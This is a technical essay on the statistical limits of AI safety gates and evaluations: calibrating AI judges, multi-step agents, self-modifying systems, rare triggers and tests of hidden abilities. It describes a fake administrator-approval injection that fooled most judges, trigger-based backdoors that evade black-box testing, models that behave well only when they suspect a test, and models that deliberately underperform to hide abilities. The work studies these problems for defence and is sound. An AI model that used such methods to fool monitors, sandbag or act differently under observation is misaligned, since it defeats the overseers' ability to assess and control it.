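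Ray calibrated 23 AI judges on 132 instructions to an agent, 35 of them malicious. At a 5% limit on misses, every judge had to block everything, regardless of its quality, because the sample was too small. Each calibration used half the data, with at most 18 malicious instructions, so it treated even a threshold with no misses as having a miss rate of at least 1/19, or 5.3%. At a 10% limit, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of legitimate ones.

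An agent that takes many actions needs a stricter limit on each. If a run has 20 steps and at most 5% of runs may include a violation, Ray's certificate limits the miss rate at each step to 0.25%, which requires at least 399 examples of violations. Calibrating on whole runs avoids dividing the limit among steps. A run then counts as a miss if any violation gets through, and a 5% limit requires at least 19 runs. However, this requires a stronger assumption, since whole runs, not just single violations, have to be exchangeable with those in use.

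Neither version covers attackers who adapt to the judge. When Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to the text that judges read, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold. If no attack can raise the miss rate at any step by more than $\eta$, the operator can compensate by calibrating to a limit lower by $\eta$. But the certificate needs an upper bound on $\eta$, and trying attacks gives only a lower bound, the largest increase found.

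### Gates that change what an agent does next

Like the exogenous information frontier, a certificate can fail if the gate changes the cases it receives. Ray proves that records of ungated runs may not be enough to determine the risk of such a gate. The proof compares two agents that each take two actions. The first action has, for example, a 10% chance of being a violation, and the gate gives every action the same score. If the gate passes the first action, both agents' second action is always harmless. If the gate blocks the first action, agent A's second action is harmless, while agent B attempts a violation half the time.

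Without a gate, the two agents produce identical records. A gate that blocks the first action and passes the second lets no violations through with agent A, but lets one through in half of agent B's runs. To remove the risk entirely, the gate has to block both of agent B's actions, which means an average of 1.4 needless blocks per run instead of 0.9. No statistical method can recover this difference from the ungated records, because they are the same for both agents.

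The threshold for blocking should take these later effects into account. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is a violation and $\Gamma$ the extra expected loss later in the run if the gate blocks now instead of passing. With the worked example's losses, Ray's rule is to block when

$$10p-(1-p)\ge\Gamma.$$

If blocking has no later effect, the threshold is 1/11. If a block adds 1 to the expected later loss, the threshold doubles to 2/11, or about 18%, and the gate should pass medium-suspicion actions.

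A gate can also perform better if it uses the history of the run. Ray calculated the lowest expected cost for three kinds of gate in a two-step model of an agent that retries, with at most 5% of runs unsafe. It was 0.55 for a gate that uses the whole run, 0.86 for one that uses only the current score and step, and 1.14 for a fixed threshold.

Runs with and without a gate should use the same tasks, because outcomes on individual tasks can change even when the totals are similar. One of Ray's gates blocked only 12% of actions. On 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. The totals are too close to show a benefit, yet the outcome changed on 51 tasks. Agents can also behave differently by chance, so repeating the ungated runs would show how many changes to expect without any gate.

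### Gates for systems that modify themselves

A gate's decisions have more lasting effects when a system proposes changes to its own weights and the gate decides which to adopt. Such a model is no longer frozen, although the gate remains outside it. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep the total risk finite over an endless series of changes and still accept infinitely many improvements. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step $n$, and $T_n$ the probability that it accepts a safe one. The two requirements are

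$$\sum_n\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_n T_n=\infty.$$

Scrivens considers gates that classify changes by a few features whose distributions overlap for safe and unsafe changes. If the Rényi divergence of some order $\alpha>1$ between these distributions is finite, Hölder's inequality gives

$$T_n\le C\,\delta_n^{\beta},\qquad \beta=1-\frac1\alpha.$$

Suppose $\delta_n=1/n^2$. If the divergence is finite for some order above 2, then $\beta$ is above 1/2, so the sum of $T_n$ is finite and the gate eventually stops accepting improvements. The same happens for any $\delta_n$ that shrinks like $1/n^p$ with $p>1$, if the divergence is finite for a high enough order. As Scrivens acknowledges, both requirements can hold if the risk shrinks more slowly, for example like $1/(n\ln^2 n)$.

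A limit also applies over a fixed number of steps. If the $\delta_n$ may total at most 1 over a million steps, the best policy is to allow a one-in-a-million risk at each step. For two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, the gate can then accept only about 87 of a million safe changes. Scrivens contrasts this with 500,000 for a "verifier", which accepts only changes it can prove safe.

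The second figure assumes that the verifier accepts half of all safe changes. The first depends heavily on the signal. If the distributions were five standard deviations apart, the same formula would allow the classifier about 597,000.

Classifying and verifying are also less different than they look, because both are rules for accepting or rejecting a change. The verifier starts from weights known to be safe by some margin $m$, uses a bound $L$ on how much behaviour can shift per unit of change in the weights, and accepts any change smaller than $m/L$. If the overlap assumption held for the full weights, every set of changes containing safe ones with positive probability would also contain unsafe ones, and this verifier couldn't exist. It succeeds because it reads the whole change and relies on a proven bound, while the classifier reads only a few features. The theorem therefore shows how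 a poor signal limits a classifier, and doesn't show that classifiers are inferior to proofs in general.

Verification is also hard to extend to large models. For a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, Scrivens's bound allows about two training steps before someone has to verify a new starting point. In a test on GPT-2, all 50 sampled changes within the accepted distance were safe, but so were 92 of 100 beyond it. "Safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had not doubled. The bound $L$ was estimated from samples, so the guarantee depended on that estimate.

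### Conditions that are rare in tests

Sampling is also limited when a model behaves differently under conditions that are rare in tests but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test almost entirely on dry roads but a customer uses in a snowy region.

Compare a model that is always safe with one that differs only under a trigger condition. The trigger occurs in a share $\varepsilon$ of tests and a share $\delta$ of real use, and it raises the loss by $L$. If none of $m$ random tests hits the trigger, both models give the same results, so the tester's estimate of the risk is the same for both. The true risks differ by $\delta L$, so the average error over the two models is at least half that. The chance that every test misses the trigger is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. For at least one of the models,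 the expected error is therefore at least

$$\tfrac12\,\delta L\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Srivastava's published bound is half as large because one step of the proof is looser.

Suppose the trigger occurs in one test in 1,000 and in 30% of real use, and $L$ is 1. After 1,000 tests, the chance that none has hit the trigger is still 37%, and the expected error is at least 0.055. The tester needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of at least one hit. Even a hit doesn't show how common the trigger is in real use.

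A tester who chooses the questions may do better. Srivastava proves a bound for this case by placing the trigger at random among all inputs, but such a trigger is on average as rare in use as in tests, so the bound is at most $\varepsilon L/4$, or 0.00025 in the example. Hiding a large risk from such a tester requires a cryptographic construction. The model misbehaves only if the prompt contains the solution to a puzzle that only the deployer can solve. The proof fails if the tester can generate puzzles along with their solutions. These are worst cases and don't show that ordinary models have such triggers.

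Access to activations can help if a probe recognizes the trigger. Suppose a probe fires on 90% of triggered inputs and 5% of others. If it fires on 30.5% of inputs in real use, the trigger's true share is

$$\frac{0.305-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.30.$$

This estimate requires a sample of real inputs and reliable figures for the probe's accuracy, but no labels for the model's answers. With 10,000 inputs, the estimate's standard error is below 0.6 percentage points.

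Srivastava goes further and claims that a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon_R^2$ is enough to estimate the total risk to within $\varepsilon_R$. The proof mistakenly corrects the average losses for the probe's errors without weighting them by how often the probe fires. If triggered inputs always cause a loss of 1 and others cause none, the true risk in the example is 0.30, but the formula converges to 0.255 as the tester collects more samples. The tester can remove this bias by weighting each average by its share of the samples, then dividing by the estimated share of triggered or untriggered inputs.

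### Models that suspect a test

Some models may behave differently in a test because they recognise it as a test. Srivastava cites earlier work as evidence that models can tell an evaluation from real use. Catching a model that behaves well only in tests may also be getting harder. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its tests of models before release, several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

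A model may behave differently on inputs it classifies as likely tests. If it does, test cases and real cases are no longer exchangeable, and neither a measured error rate nor a conformal certificate carries over to real use. The size of the problem depends on how often the model also classifies real inputs as likely tests. If it does so as often as during testing, the difference in behavior may be small.

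Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 95% of test cases. In the worst case, only the other 5% are informative about how it acts when it suspects nothing. A thousand tests without misbehaviour would normally put the rate of misbehaviour below about 0.3%, but here only fifty of them would be informative, which puts the rate when the model suspects nothing below about 6%. Those fifty may also be unusual cases, and the model may have suspected a test in some of them without writing it down.

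Sampling real use addresses the problem more directly than writing more realistic tests, though such tests may also help. An operator can run the wrapper on live traffic without enforcing its verdicts and have people label a random sample of answers, including ones the wrapper would pass. The operator could also enforce the verdicts on a random share of runs to measure how blocking changes an agent's behaviour.

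### Showing that a model lacks an ability

An operator might decide that a model needs no filter for a dangerous subject because the model failed every test question about that subject. Mahran's partition theory shows what this inference assumes. The theory describes an agent by its *partition*, which groups the inputs that the agent can't tell apart and so has to answer the same way.

Suppose a model is shown photographs of an edible mushroom and a poisonous lookalike and asked whether each is edible. If it can't tell them apart, it gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong. So a model that gets both right can tell them apart, unless it guessed luckily. Testing more pairs of photographs would rule out lucky guesses.

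A wrong answer doesn't prove the opposite. Let model B distinguish every pair of inputs that a weaker model C distinguishes. Then some function $h$ converts what B perceives into what C perceives. Write $P_B(s)$ and $P_C(s)$ for what the models perceive of input $s$, and $E_C$ for the rule that C uses to reply. Since

$$E_C\big(h(P_B(s))\big)=E_C\big(P_C(s)\big)$$

for every $s$, B can give exactly C's replies. No test that reads only behaviour can then tell the two models apart, however many questions it contains. An argument from behavioural tests that a model lacks an ability therefore has to assume that the model is cooperating.

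Failure is therefore a poor sign of concealment. A detector that flagged every model that failed to draw a distinction would flag honestly weak models and miss a concealing model that perfectly imitated the evaluator's own level. Mahran concludes that tests of concealment detectors should include honestly weak models as a comparison.

We can conclude less from these theorems about what real models can do. They show that a suitable rule for imitation exists, not that model B can compute it or has information about how C would answer. Many abilities also require distinguishing between prompts, but that is rarely enough. Copying counts as perception in this theory, so a language model that can repeat any prompt word for word distinguishes all prompts, even if it can't answer any of them.

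Testers can get more evidence by altering a copy of the model. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues (2025) that added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally lowers test scores, but it raised the scores of models instructed to underperform, in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. One explanation is that the noise disrupts the concealment before it damages the ability. The result is consistent with the theorem because the noisy copy is a different model.

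An evaluator can also get evidence from a record that the model can't influence. Suppose the model controls its written reasoning but not its action log, and the evaluator rejects any combination of the two that no real situation could produce. Mahran proves that the model can then mislead the evaluator only about situations that leave identical logs.
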